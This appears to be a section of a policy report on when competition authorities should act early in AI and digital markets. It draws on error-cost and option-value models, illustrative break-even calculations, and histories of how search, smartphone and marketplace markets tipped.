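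The Commission openly includes strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to make its own choices without depending on foreign suppliers, among its reasons. Ribera mentioned it when she announced the order, and eight days later she said that the power of digital companies was "increasingly a question about sovereignty", according to MLex (2026). In an October 2024 speech, the French competition authority also urged enforcers to be "mindful of other policy objectives" to help European champions emerge (Autorité de la concurrence (2024)). In March 2026, however, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities but that parliaments decide on them, according to extracts published by the European Commission.

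American officials take a harsher view. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, criticised the EU's gatekeeper rules for their "hostility toward American firms", MLex reported. But simple protectionism does not explain the WhatsApp case well. The best-known beneficiary, OpenAI, is American, and Brazil acted five months before the Commission without any European industry to favour. Ribera has said that around 75% of the new players that benefit from European regulation are American, according to the CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves* (the site has no connection with the Brazilian authority). The figure is rounded and Ribera has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible that most of the beneficiaries are American. The Commission might still want to reduce the power of Meta and Google even if other American companies gain first,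 in the hope that some of Europe's 6,700 AI start-ups gain later.

The Commission acted against Meta despite the risk of American retaliation, which suggests that regulators don't simply act where they meet least resistance. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs in response to European action against American technology companies, as The Irish Times' *EU readies tougher tech enforcement in 2026 as Trump warns of retaliation* (2026) describes.

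### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that society can change a technology easily while it is young, but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, habits and towns have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct cheaply once they knew more, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

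The dilemma alone cannot explain why regulators now act sooner, because they also faced it in 2005 and waited. They must now worry less about their own ignorance or more about the harm that delay could cause. Vestager gave grounds for both in her speech, since she thought that authorities could already see where AI was heading and that the large companies were already in place.

Her confidence may have been premature. In February 2024 she saw "barriers to entry everywhere". By September, Kowalski and colleagues, who worked in her department, were describing a race to build smaller models that could run on a phone. They wrote that, until recently, people had assumed only developers of a certain size could recover their costs and compete. But they also listed several barriers that remained.

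Collingridge's argument is more useful for explaining what kind of early action authorities choose. They can use studies, which don't commit anyone to a course of action, or interim orders, which expire. An order to restore earlier terms also requires less foresight than most orders, because the market has already operated with open access.

### Refighting the last war

Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), an article from an economic consultancy that advises companies in competition cases, describes part of the impulse to regulate as a wish for a digital "do-over" and advises against acting on it. It accepts that authorities may have done too little about earlier digital markets, but argues that this "teaches us nothing about the risk of early over-enforcement". The logic is sound, since evidence about the harm from acting late cannot show how much harm acting early would do. In May 2024 the Centre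 for European Reform, a think tank, also saw little reason to force radical changes while there were many start-ups and the large firms were competing with one another. It warned that early intervention could deter investors, who need the prospect of large profits to justify the risk.

Other critics question the agencies' motives. The economist Cristina Caffarra wants closer scrutiny of AI, but she thinks agencies carry "collective guilt" about the past twenty years and are trying to look tougher (Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*). *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the FTC aims to "insert itself into every corner of the U.S. economy".

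Critics who say regulators are fighting the "last war" describe the same behaviour as the officials do, but the two sides disagree about whether the old lesson fits the new market. It fits the WhatsApp case fairly well, and Compass Lexecon itself counts refusing access to an established platform among the concerns that look familiar. The consultancy is more doubtful that AI answers in search results are a repeat of Google Shopping.

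The charge that agencies are seeking relevance is much harder to test. Agencies have roughly made many speeches and issued few orders about AI model developers, which is what we would expect both from an agency that mainly wanted attention and from a cautious one trying to understand a new market.

### The awkward cases

The American record shows that regret alone does not make regulators act sooner. Khan and Kanter said much the same as their European counterparts, and Khan rejected shielding national champions from competition law. Yet her agency's main work on competition in AI ended in a staff report on partnerships, which the FTC (2025) published three days before the change of administration. Part of the reason is that American agencies usually have to persuade a judge before they can change a company's conduct, and judges have resisted their attempts to break up Google and Meta. Khan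 was also still asking in March 2024 whether existing law would be sufficient for AI.

Politics may have mattered more since then. In September 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of AI companies over possible harm to consumers, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). That investigation concerns consumer protection rather than market power. But Ferguson, the FTC chair, is not simply protecting the industry. That month he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

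In Britain, political priorities seem to have softened the tone. Cardell spoke of "real concerns" about AI in April 2024. That November, after a new government had made growth its main aim, she presented the CMA's AI work as contributing to that aim (Cardell (2024), in *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*). Meanwhile, the CMA moved quickly against much older businesses. Just over a year into its new regime for powerful digital firms, it had made three uncontested designations, according to the CMA's *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world*. By June 2026 it was investigating Microsoft, founded in 1975, over business software, with AI as one of the issues (Adshead (2026), in *The £1,100 lock-in*). Like the Broadcom order, these cases suggest that regulators enforce faster when they have a suitable power, whether or not the market is new.

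Germany is the best evidence that uncertainty slows regulators. Its special powers do not require proof of dominance in a particular market, so the usual legal obstacle is lower. Mundt nevertheless said there had been no proceedings on AI ecosystems so far and that authorities were on a "learning curve", according to Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*. He saw no need for new tools, and his office had seven other proceedings under way at the time.

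The practical explanation fits these cases best. Available powers and simple remedies account for much of the difference in speed, including the quick action against older firms. They do not explain why the Commission did not use its interim powers in the Google Shopping case but later used them against Meta, since the legal test was the same. Regret, especially as Ribera describes it, is the most likely reason for that change of attitude. In September 2026 she said that a key focus had been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". That would also explain why the Commission has acted against old platforms but not AI developers. But the attitude had begun to change by 2019, when the Commission acted against Broadcom, so AI cannot have been the original cause.

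There is some evidence that vested interests slow regulators down, but it is thin, and in this report it comes largely from one American ruling. How much European autonomy and the agencies' own ambitions matter is still conjecture, because the evidence consists of speeches and critics' inferences. A better test of the autonomy motive would be whether the Commission acted just as quickly against a European platform that shut out American AI assistants.

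## When is it better to act before the evidence is in?

Acting early risks an unneeded intervention, while waiting risks missing a needed one. Oxera's *Tipping*, an article from an economic consultancy, points out that a regulator that wants to miss fewer tipping markets has to intervene more often, and some of those interventions will prove unnecessary. Better information would reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time. Regret about past delays is therefore not enough to decide how early to act, because that depends on which error would do more harm and which could still be corrected later.

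### Which mistake corrects itself?

In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) assumed that American courts would often misjudge business practices, and compared the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a court wrongly tolerates a harmful practice, the monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors and the loss shrinks. If it wrongly condemns a useful practice, other firms must abandon it too because courts follow precedent, and the benefit may never return. Easterbrook concluded that courts should lean towards excusing doubtful practices, though he admitted that the market's correction "may be a long time coming".

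He was especially worried about new practices. A successful innovation hurts competitors at once, while economists may need years to work out why customers benefit, so competitors can sue before anyone can explain the benefits to a court. A ban is then hard to overturn, because firms accused of breaking it usually deny the conduct instead of arguing that it helps customers, and judges get few chances to reconsider. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers could never dictate retail prices, and it did not lift this automatic ban until 2007. But some bans end much sooner, such as the automatic ban on dividing up dealers' territories, which the court dropped in 1977 after only ten years.

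Lawyers call this way of comparing mistakes error-cost analysis. Under it, the best rule minimises the total loss from harmful practices that escape, useful practices that courts condemn or deter, and the expense of the legal system itself. Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook* treats this as one of the two central insights of Easterbrook's article. The method itself does not favour restraint, and Easterbrook's case for restraint depends heavily on his assumption that markets correct their mistakes faster than courts do.

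Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts error-cost analysis but disputes the assumption that new competitors will erode market power. Authorities could safely worry less about missed interventions only if this happened often enough, far enough and quickly enough. Defenders of the assumption point to General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, which all lost their dominance. Baker replies that such firms generally kept it for decades first. He also cites a study of 81 international cartels (agreements between competitors to keep prices high), which lasted more than eight years on average even though authorities broke up most of them. Cartels differ from dominant firms, but they should be harder to sustain because each member can gain by cheating on the others.

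Strong network effects make self-correction even less likely. Easterbrook relied on high prices to attract competitors and on customers to switch to them. Many digital services charge users nothing, although high advertising prices may attract competitors. In a market that has tipped to one firm, even a better product may not win users over. Even a broadly sympathetic 2020 article in Regulation, a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, accepts that Easterbrook's view of the relative harms needs "some adjustment".

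Deutscher (2022), in *Reshaping Digital Competition*, argues that legislators writing new laws for large platforms, including the EU's Digital Markets Act (then still a proposal), have rejected the old belief that unneeded interventions do more harm than missed ones. The laws let authorities act against conduct that might do great harm without having to show that the harm is more likely than not. This can be rational, since a 20% chance of losing 100 is worse than an 80% chance of losing 10.

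Easterbrook's argument remains strongest against final judgments and permanent rules. An interim order expires and binds only the firm it names, so a mistake should do less lasting damage. But other firms will still take note of it. Baker warns against judging a rule only by the cases that reach court. If the penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant were ruinous, nobody would do it and courts would make no errors, but even a doctor on an urgent call would have to park elsewhere. The WhatsApp order could deter other platforms from opening their interfaces in the same way.

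### Keeping both options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more precise reason to delay, in an article on environmental preservation. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in a year. The dam is worth 10. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18, and in a year the government will know which. On average the valley is worth 9, so the dam looks slightly better. But a government that waits can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves valuable, which gives an average of 14. Even if the delay reduces that average by 1, waiting is better than building now.

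Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value." Delaying a dam has option value because the government can still build it later, but nobody can restore a valley once it is flooded. If both choices were equally easy to undo, the government could pick the one that looked better and change its mind later.

Applied to competition policy, the argument favours whichever step keeps the authority's options open, which is close to Collingridge's advice to choose policies that people can correct easily. In a fast-moving market, that step may be a temporary order rather than inaction or a permanent rule. Permanent rules are hard to undo because legislators have to find time to repeal them and, as Easterbrook observed, prohibitions create constituencies among the firms they protect. Inaction can also close off options, because the market may tip in the meantime, and a tipped market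 is hard to undo too.

Whether to act early also depends on how the authority gets its information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, note that in Arrow and Fisher's setting the information arrives by itself. A competition authority often learns what a practice does only if it lets the practice go ahead, so intervening early can prevent it from learning whether the intervention was needed. If an authority orders Meta to keep rival assistants on WhatsApp, it can learn how many people use them there, but not whether they would have survived without the order. The months in which Meta did exclude them offer some evidence, but there would be none if the order had come before the ban.

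### Letting a firm go ahead and checking later

The economists Ottaviani and Wickelgren model this problem, most simply in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* (2011). A firm proposes a merger, and the authority can block it or let it through. If the merger goes ahead, everyone learns after one period whether it is good or bad for society. The authority can then undo it, at a cost k, and will do so if the harm still to come exceeds k.

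Suppose a merger has a 40% chance of bringing society a gain of 10 a year and a 60% chance of causing a loss of 10 a year, and its effects last five years. (These numbers, too, are illustrative.) The average effect is a loss of 2 a year, or 10 in all, so an authority with only one chance to decide would block it. An authority that can undo a bad merger after the first year can expect

0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × (10 + k) = 14 − 0.6k.

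If undoing the merger costs 5, allowing it has an expected gain of 11, so the authority should allow it even if it thinks the merger will probably do harm. Allowing the merger breaks even when undoing it costs about 23. If the cost is between 23 and 40, the authority would still undo a bad merger after a year, but it should have blocked the deal at the start. Above 40, undoing the merger would cost more than the four remaining years of harm, so the authority would leave even a bad merger in place.

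The full model allows for a range of outcomes and gives the same rule, which is to block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and reversal costs are high enough. The authority should tolerate higher reversal costs when the activity will last longer, because it has more time to use what it learns. It should also tolerate them when the possible outcomes are more spread out around the same average. In this model, greater uncertainty is a reason to let the firm proceed, because the authority can let the activity continue if it goes well and stop it if it goes badly.

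But the firm will anticipate the review and change its behaviour. Consider a merger that lets two firms improve their product. If competitors can make the same improvement, customers gain a lot but the merged firm earns little. If they cannot, the merged firm gains market power and large profits, and the authority undoes the merger. The firms can keep the merger only when it earns them little, so they may never merge, even if the deal would benefit society on average. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this the chilling effect. In a numerical example in their appendix, the authority would undo the activity in only one case in six, yet that prospect makes a socially useful project unprofitable for some firms.

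An authority can avoid the chilling effect by promising not to review a deal again, or by compensating firms when it reverses one. It could also promise a more lenient review, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had kept its word. The effect arises only if society gains more than the firm does from the outcomes that the authority would let stand. This is often true of new products but usually not of excluding rivals from an established platform, so the chilling effect is a weaker objection to the WhatsApp order than to a rule on how companies may launch new assistants.

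Review can also improve a firm's conduct, which Ottaviani and Wickelgren call the discipline effect. If only the firm knows whether a merger has cut its costs, the authority has to judge from prices, and a firm with real savings may charge less to prove that it has them. The two economists suggest that Facebook's limits on forwarding WhatsApp messages, which reduced misinformation, could have been an attempt to win policymakers' goodwill. In their model, however, customers gain only during the review, because the firm returns to its most profitable price afterward. A low price also usually fails as a signal when the authority wants to know how much market power the merger created, because the firm with the most power has the most to gain from imitating a harmless one.

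A firm may also deliberately make its activity harder to undo. When the Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it expected the two services to be difficult to integrate. Facebook then integrated them significantly, and the Commission fined it for supplying inaccurate information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren treat the integration as a possible case of a company raising the cost of a break-up. They prove that a firm that can choose the cost of reversing its deal will set it higher than is best for society. This does not prove that the firm will set it higher than ordinary business reasons would justify, because the firm itself bears the cost if the authority undoes the deal anyway.

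A firm's best tactic for preventing a reversal depends on what the authority cares about. Many competition authorities give weight only to consumers, so harm to the firm would not deter them. The firm therefore has reason to make a reversal more harmful to consumers, for instance by combining services so closely that users would suffer if anyone separated them. All of these reactions make reversals rarer, so the small number of mergers that authorities have undone is poor evidence that they were right to approve the rest.

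In the model, high reversal costs favour early action, but uncertainty favours letting the firm proceed. For digital markets, the paper says only that a shift towards earlier control might be sensible to the extent that authorities have already learned from past digital mergers. *When to Step in*, a summary from Ottaviani's own university, Bocconi, goes further and reports that the two economists favour acting in advance in digital markets because uncertainty and reversal costs are both high there.

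The model also assumes that the cost of reversal stays the same while the authority learns, and that the authority learns the whole truth in one period. But in a tipping market, as in Collingridge's dilemma, reversal becomes more expensive as the facts become clearer. In *Ex post or ex ante?*, a different model of merger control, later review is best when firms can cheaply supply verifiable evidence of both their efficiencies and their market power. Firms in a young market may find that difficult because they have little history.

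### The precautionary principle

Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that the authority can estimate the probability of each possible outcome. Lianos argues in *Synthetic futures and competition law* that it often cannot do so for AI. Sometimes officials know what might happen but not how likely it is, and sometimes they cannot even list the possibilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs those probabilities, and Lianos thinks it also tends to underestimate rare disasters in systems with strong feedback, such as markets with network effects, which can change suddenly and sometimes irreversibly.

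He therefore wants competition authorities to use the precautionary principle, an idea best known from environmental law. The weak version holds only that uncertainty about a serious threat does not normally justify doing nothing. The strong version obliges a regulator to act as soon as the evidence of a threat passes a minimum level. In competition law, a precautionary authority would accept more unnecessary interventions to miss fewer necessary ones. It might presume that certain practices are harmful unless the firm shows otherwise. Its remedies should be proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is, and it should introduce them in steps so that it can learn from each one.

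American merger law has been partly precautionary since 1914, when Congress prohibited acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In the 1960s the government, with the Supreme Court's support, blocked mergers that would have raised concentration only moderately. Enforcers largely abandoned this approach from the late 1970s. Even Baker, who wants more enforcement, accepts that the earlier, stricter rules probably discouraged firms from cutting costs and becoming more efficient. Precaution can therefore do harm, though we can't tell from his remark how much it did.

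The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because it demands action on speculative evidence even when regulation is expensive. Regulation creates risks too, so a consistent regulator would also have to take precautions against regulating. Lianos answers that authorities should weigh the risks of acting against the risks of not acting, and count the lost benefits of a restricted activity as a possible harm. This is sensible, but it brings back much of the cost-benefit comparison the principle was meant to replace.

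Aurelien Portuese, another critic whom Lianos discusses, wants a separate "innovation principle" to balance the precautionary one. Lianos replies that precaution can itself protect innovation by keeping several lines of development open. The Commission reasoned similarly about WhatsApp when it tried to preserve small assistants that might one day challenge the large ones. But nobody knows which small firms will do so, and most will probably fail whatever regulators do.

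Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, attribute the principle of acting before the evidence is in to excessive pessimism. Leading firms in a new technology have had little time to fall, so the first leaders look more secure than they are. Scholars and officials also often fail to imagine where the next competitor will come from. Manne and Auer cite the American case against Microsoft around 2000 as a warning, arguing that many of the fears behind it did not come true, for reasons unrelated to the case. Baker, however, cites Microsoft as a firm that kept durable power by excluding new technologies. If officials do tend to expect the worst, that is a good reason to discount their warnings, but not to treat the risk as zero.

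Lianos's ranking of responses is harder to defend. He would allow the strongest measures, possibly including a ban, when there is no prior evidence about harmful outcomes but the threat is high and containing it later would be impossible or very expensive. He reserves ordinary case-by-case analysis for threats whose outcomes and odds are known. This would let an authority take its most drastic action when it knew least. It is also unclear how the authority could tell that a threat was high without some evidence of what might go wrong. EU courts already reject "purely hypothetical" effects on competition, which seems a reasonable minimum standard.

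Lianos's history of pricing algorithms is a better argument for acting in steps. In the mid-2010s, officials began to worry that such algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between people. Evidence was scarce at first, and in 2020 Schrepel called the issue "fundamentally unimportant" for competition law. But experiments found that simple learning algorithms could charge inflated prices without communicating, a study of German petrol stations suggested that algorithms made high prices easier to sustain, and later simulations raised similar concerns about large language models. Studying the problem early took few resources and proved useful. A general ban at that stage would have rested on little evidence, and customers would have lost any benefits the algorithms brought.

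Lianos treats uncertainty as a reason for caution, while in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model it is a reason to let the firm proceed. The difference is mostly about whether the authority can easily undo the damage if things go badly. If it can, it can reasonably experiment. Otherwise experimenting has no advantage, and even a fairly small chance of lasting harm may be the deciding factor.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

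A simple formula can bring most of these disagreements together. An authority can act now, or it can wait and try to repair the damage if the market tips. Acting now is better when

p × e × [(1 − r)L + K] > C.

- p is the chance of harmful tipping.
- e is the share of that harm that early action prevents.
- L is the loss from harmful tipping.
- r is the part of the loss that a late remedy recovers.
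- K is the cost of the late remedy.
- C is the cost of early action.

If the authority waits and the market tips, society loses the amount in square brackets, which is the unrecoverable part of the loss plus the cost of trying to recover the loss. Multiplying this amount by p gives the average loss from waiting, and multiplying that by e gives the part early action would prevent. The authority incurs C whether or not the market would have tipped.

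Suppose L is 100, K is 5, e is 0.5 and C is 8. If a late remedy recovers a tenth of the loss, the expression in brackets is 95 and early action saves half of that, or 47.5. Acting now is then worthwhile if p is above 8/47.5, or about 17%. The table shows how this break-even point changes if late remedies recover more of the loss, or if the authority can use a temporary order that costs only 2.

| Early action | Late remedy recovers 10% | Late remedy recovers 80% |
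|---|---|---|
| Costs 8 | 17% | 64% |
| Temporary order, costs 2 | 4% | 16% |

In these terms, Easterbrook expects L to be modest because competitors will arrive, and C to be large because mistaken rulings last. Baker thinks L is larger. Manne and Auer suspect that officials exaggerate p, and Lianos doubts that anyone can estimate it. Earlier digital markets offer some evidence on r, e and C, but not precise values.

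Lianos's problem is less serious than it seems, because the authority only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point. Suppose officials know only that p is between 5% and 30%, and that a late remedy would recover little. They can't tell whether an early action that costs 8 is worthwhile, because its break-even point of 17% falls within that range. But the whole range is above the 4% needed to justify the temporary order. Cheap, reversible measures are therefore easier to justify when p is uncertain, and an authority needs no special principle to reach that conclusion.

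A temporary order may also achieve less than a permanent one. If it prevented a quarter of the harm instead of half, its break-even points would double to 8% and 32%. If the action that costs 8 prevented only a quarter, and a late remedy recovered 80% of the loss, the break-even point would be 128%, so acting early would not be worthwhile even if harmful tipping were certain.

Regulators can easily set p too high by confusing it with the chance that the market tips. Oxera notes that a tipped market can remain contestable, for example if many new users are still arriving and a rival can win them. If a market has a 50% chance of tipping, a 60% chance of becoming entrenched if it tips, and a 70% chance that the harm then outweighs the benefits, p is only 21%.

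The formula has no separate term for the benefits of tipping either, so L should be the loss that remains after subtracting them. Oxera's example of such benefits comes from the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, two types of high-definition disc. Until Blu-ray won in 2008, each format offered only some films, and afterwards people no longer had to choose between formats. If an order stops a market from tipping when tipping would have been harmless, C includes the lost convenience.

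C should also include the effect on firms outside the case, such as platforms that decide to keep their interfaces closed. The values of r and K can also change, because a firm that expects a late remedy can make it less effective and more expensive. Both changes would lower the break-even point.

The chance to learn more makes the biggest difference. The formula compares acting now with repairing the damage after the market has tipped, but an authority might instead wait a year for better evidence and still act before the market tips. Suppose p is 25%, a late remedy would recover 10% of the harm, and in a year the authority will know for certain whether harmful tipping is coming. Acting then would prevent only 40% of the harm, compared with 50% now. If action costs 8, acting now brings an average gain of 3.9, while waiting a year and acting only if necessary brings 7.5. The authority should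 therefore wait, even though p is well above the formula's break-even point of 17%.

If a temporary order costs 2, acting now is slightly better than waiting, at 9.9 against 9.0, because avoiding an unneeded order saves little. If the market moves so fast that acting after a year would prevent only 20% of the harm, the authority should act now at either cost.

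## When did earlier digital markets tip, and could regulators have seen it coming?

Waiting for better evidence only helps if it arrives while rivals can still compete for the market. The European and American investigations of Google's search engine began after it had probably already won. The timing was better with smartphones, because the FTC was examining Google's contracts with phone companies while that market was tipping. Its lawyers had figures showing how fast people were moving to mobile search, but the agency closed the case without acting on them.

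### General search

Early search engines such as AltaVista and Lycos matched keywords and often returned irrelevant results. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 with a better method, which ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. By 2000 Google was the largest search engine and had become the default on Yahoo, then one of the biggest sites on the web.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority recounts this history in its guide to tipping, but found little precise data on shares before 2009. By that year Google already had more than 90% of searches worldwide, and it has stayed at about that level for at least 15 years. American figures differ, partly because they vary by source.

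| Year | Area and measure | Google | Largest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | World, Statcounter | Over 90% | – |
| 2009 | United States, all queries | 80% | – |
| 2012 | United States, comScore | 67% | Yahoo 15%, Bing 14% |
| 2020 | United States, all queries | Nearly 90% | Bing about 6% |
| 2024 | World, Statcounter | 91% | Bing about 4% |

In 2012, FTC staff relied on comScore's figure for Google's share of search, which is probably too low. It left almost a third of the market to Microsoft and Yahoo, which made the market look more competitive than it was. Yahoo had replaced its own search technology with Bing's, and Microsoft was losing about $2 billion a year on Bing.

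The market therefore tipped at some point between 2000 and 2009, and the data do not allow a closer date. Microsoft was still trying to compete well after Google's lead had become very hard to overturn, and spent more than $4.5 billion on Bing in 2010 alone.

The Danish authority thinks data mattered most, especially for rare searches. In the American search case, the court noted that 93% of unique search phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A larger audience also lets Google test more changes and tolerate more failures, and it attracts advertisers, whose money funds further improvements. The authority's ranking is a judgement about one market. It adds that anti-competitive practices may also have helped Google stay on top.

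The Commission opened its search case in November 2010, and the FTC began its own inquiry in June 2011. Both came at least a year, and perhaps many years, too late to stop the market from tipping. But a regulator would have struggled to act in 2002, when Google was winning because its results were better. The payments for default placement that an American court later condemned date from the mid-2000s, so an authority had at most about four years to challenge them before the market had clearly tipped. The US Justice Department did intervene just before that period ended. In November 2008 Google dropped an advertising deal with Yahoo because the department was about to sue.

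### Smartphones

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and opened its App Store a year later. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. In December 2009 the two systems together had 30% of the American smartphone market. Two years later they had 77%, with Android at 47% and Apple at 30%, while BlackBerry had 16% and Microsoft 5%. FTC economists cited these figures in 2012, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the agency's leaked papers.

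Much of the change came from an indirect network effect, in which more apps attracted phone buyers and more buyers attracted app developers. Apple's store had more than 100,000 apps by November 2009 and about a million four years later. Google also gave Android to phone makers for free and shared search revenue with them, so they had little reason to pay for another system or write their own.

The end of 2011 is a reasonable date for the tipping point in the United States, though this was less clear at the time. Microsoft had just partnered with Nokia, and it kept trying to sell Windows phones for several more years. An authority that wanted to preserve a third system had roughly two years to notice the danger and act.

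The FTC's inquiry began within that period, but it concerned the search engine on the phone, not the operating system. The European Commission opened its Android case in April 2015, 40 months after the two leading operating systems had reached a combined 77% share in the United States. The Russian authority ruled on Google's Android terms that September, too late for anyone to make BlackBerry competitive again.

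The Commission's main concern was that Google used Android to protect its position in search. It said this conduct began in 2011, when Android was already doing very well. Earlier action against Google's contracts would therefore have helped rival search engines more than rival phone operating systems.

### Two marketplaces

eBay started in 1995, and Yahoo opened a competing auction site in 1998. Good yearly shares are hard to find, but two economists tested the market directly. Their reasoning was that if two auction sites can last side by side, a seller should earn about the same on each. Otherwise sellers would move to the better one, buyers would follow them, and the gap would grow.

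For *How Much Is a Dollar Worth*, Brown and Morgan (2006) sold identical items on eBay and Yahoo. Revenue was 20 to 70% higher on eBay, which also attracted about two more buyers per seller, so they concluded that the market was tipping. Newswise reported that in an earlier round with silver dollars, eBay had almost 60% more bidders and 30% higher prices, and that Morgan already thought the result could matter for antitrust. Yahoo closed its American auction site in June 2007, eight months after the working paper came out.

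In this rare case, researchers recognized that a market was tipping before the losing competitor left. But their working paper came late, eleven years after eBay started, and their experiment could not show when the tipping had become irreversible.

A Danish example shows how easily an authority could look at the wrong number. Bilbasen, a used-car advertising site, opened in 2000. Its rival Biltorvet followed in 2001 but admitted only members of a dealers' association until 2004. By 2014 the two carried about the same number of advertisements, yet Bilbasen had five times as many visits. An authority that counted only advertisements would have thought the market was evenly split. A boycott of Bilbasen by Peugeot dealers may also have inflated Biltorvet's count. The Danish Competition Council ruled against the boycott in 2022 without deciding whether the market had tipped.

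### What merger reviewers expected

Reviewers have to make forecasts, and many of those forecasts turn out to be wrong. A wrong forecast is a missed warning only if the reviewers had good evidence against it or could easily have obtained some. Otherwise, criticism of the forecast is mostly hindsight.

The FTC cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which supplied software for placing advertisements on websites, in December 2007, and the European Commission cleared it in March 2008. Both expected other suppliers to keep the market competitive. One FTC commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she predicted that the market would develop differently. In April 2025 an American court found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology, including the one in which DoubleClick had been strong. The FTC majority had therefore been warned, but it is less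 clear that they could have proved the danger in court. The 2025 ruling also rested on what Google did after the purchase.

In May 2010 the FTC let Google buy AdMob, a mobile advertising network, largely because Apple was about to become a competitor. The American Antitrust Institute (2010), a group that favours strong enforcement, called the decision understandable. But it warned that a market dominated by Google and Apple would probably not be competitive enough, and that Apple planned to sell advertisements only inside apps, not on mobile websites. The FTC was wrong to rely on Apple, which closed its network in 2016. The institute did not foresee that exit either, but the weakness it pointed out was already visible in 2010, so the FTC missed a warning, though a modest one.

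Britain's competition authority cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram in August 2012, when Instagram was less than two years old and had no revenue. The authority saw several other strong photo apps and did not expect Instagram to become a serious competitor for advertising soon. The Competition and Markets Authority later commissioned the consultancy Lear to review this decision and others. *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019) examines four British clearances from 2011 to 2013, including Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze. It assesses whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and how each market developed afterwards (International Competition Network, 2023).

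The reviewers found gaps in every decision but stressed that these were properly visible only with hindsight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views*. That seems too generous on advertising, which the authority had not fully analysed, a main criticism of the Instagram and Waze decisions. Facebook and Google already depended on advertising revenue in 2012, so the question was obvious even though nobody could have known how large Instagram would become.

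Such forecasts are especially difficult when the company is young. In a related paper, Argentesi and co-authors examined acquisitions by Amazon, Facebook and Google, and found that nearly 60% of the companies bought were four years old or younger. People still disagree about whether the Instagram decision was a mistake, since Meta won the American case against the purchase in 2025.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the Commission recognised that messaging had network effects, but thought that people could easily use several apps and switch between them. It now considers, provisionally, that Meta has dominated messaging since at least January 2023. The market had nine years to change, so the forecast may have been sound when the Commission made it. The Commission later fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information about integrating the two services. Facebook's staff had already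 known that matching users' accounts was technically possible, but the Commission said that correct information would not have changed its decision.

### What the FTC's staff knew about mobile search

The best evidence about what regulators could have known comes from documents that the FTC never meant to publish. Its lawyers and its economists each wrote a long memo on Google, dated 8 August 2012. Edelman's *Beyond the FTC Memorandum* describes how the agency accidentally gave a newspaper the even-numbered pages of the lawyers' memo. In March 2021 Politico published 312 pages of memos from both groups.

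The economists wrote that phones accounted for only 8% of searches and an even smaller share of advertising revenue, though this was "changing rapidly". They thought users could switch search engines with "a few taps", and they expected BlackBerry and Windows to keep the phone market competitive. Android and Apple's combined share of that market had risen from 30% to 77% in two years, and the economists concluded from this that shares could change quickly again. But a tipping market would show the same rise, and they do not seem to have considered that possibility.

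The lawyers had better figures. Google's own documents showed that phones accounted for 9.5% of its queries in 2010 and 17.3% in 2011. Both Google and Microsoft expected mobile searches to overtake desktop ones. If phones had gained the same 7.8 points every year, they would have passed half of all searches in 2016. The actual share was about 62% by 2021.

Google was the default search engine on 86% of phones because of agreements with Apple and the four largest American carriers. The FTC's lawyers wanted to end the exclusive terms, but the commissioners refused because they thought mobile search was only a small part of the market, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021). EPIC is a campaign group, but the memos support its account of the disagreement. The FTC missed a warning, since its own files contained evidence against the commissioners' view.

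It also missed an easy check, which was to find out how much Google paid to be the default search engine. Ken Heyer, a senior FTC economist who opposed bringing a case, suggested this because nobody would pay much for something worthless. Luu found no sign in the papers that anyone followed his suggestion. Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014 and $20 billion in 2022.

The two sides also disagreed about data, the factor the Danish authority later ranked first. The economists pointed out that by December 2011 Microsoft handled as many searches as Google had two years earlier, so it should have had enough data to learn from. But Microsoft had to compete with Google's current results. The lawyers thought a larger audience still gave Google an advantage, and they had evidence that Google agreed. When Microsoft was trying to win AOL's search business, a Google executive argued that making AOL somewhat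 stronger was better than letting Bing grow.

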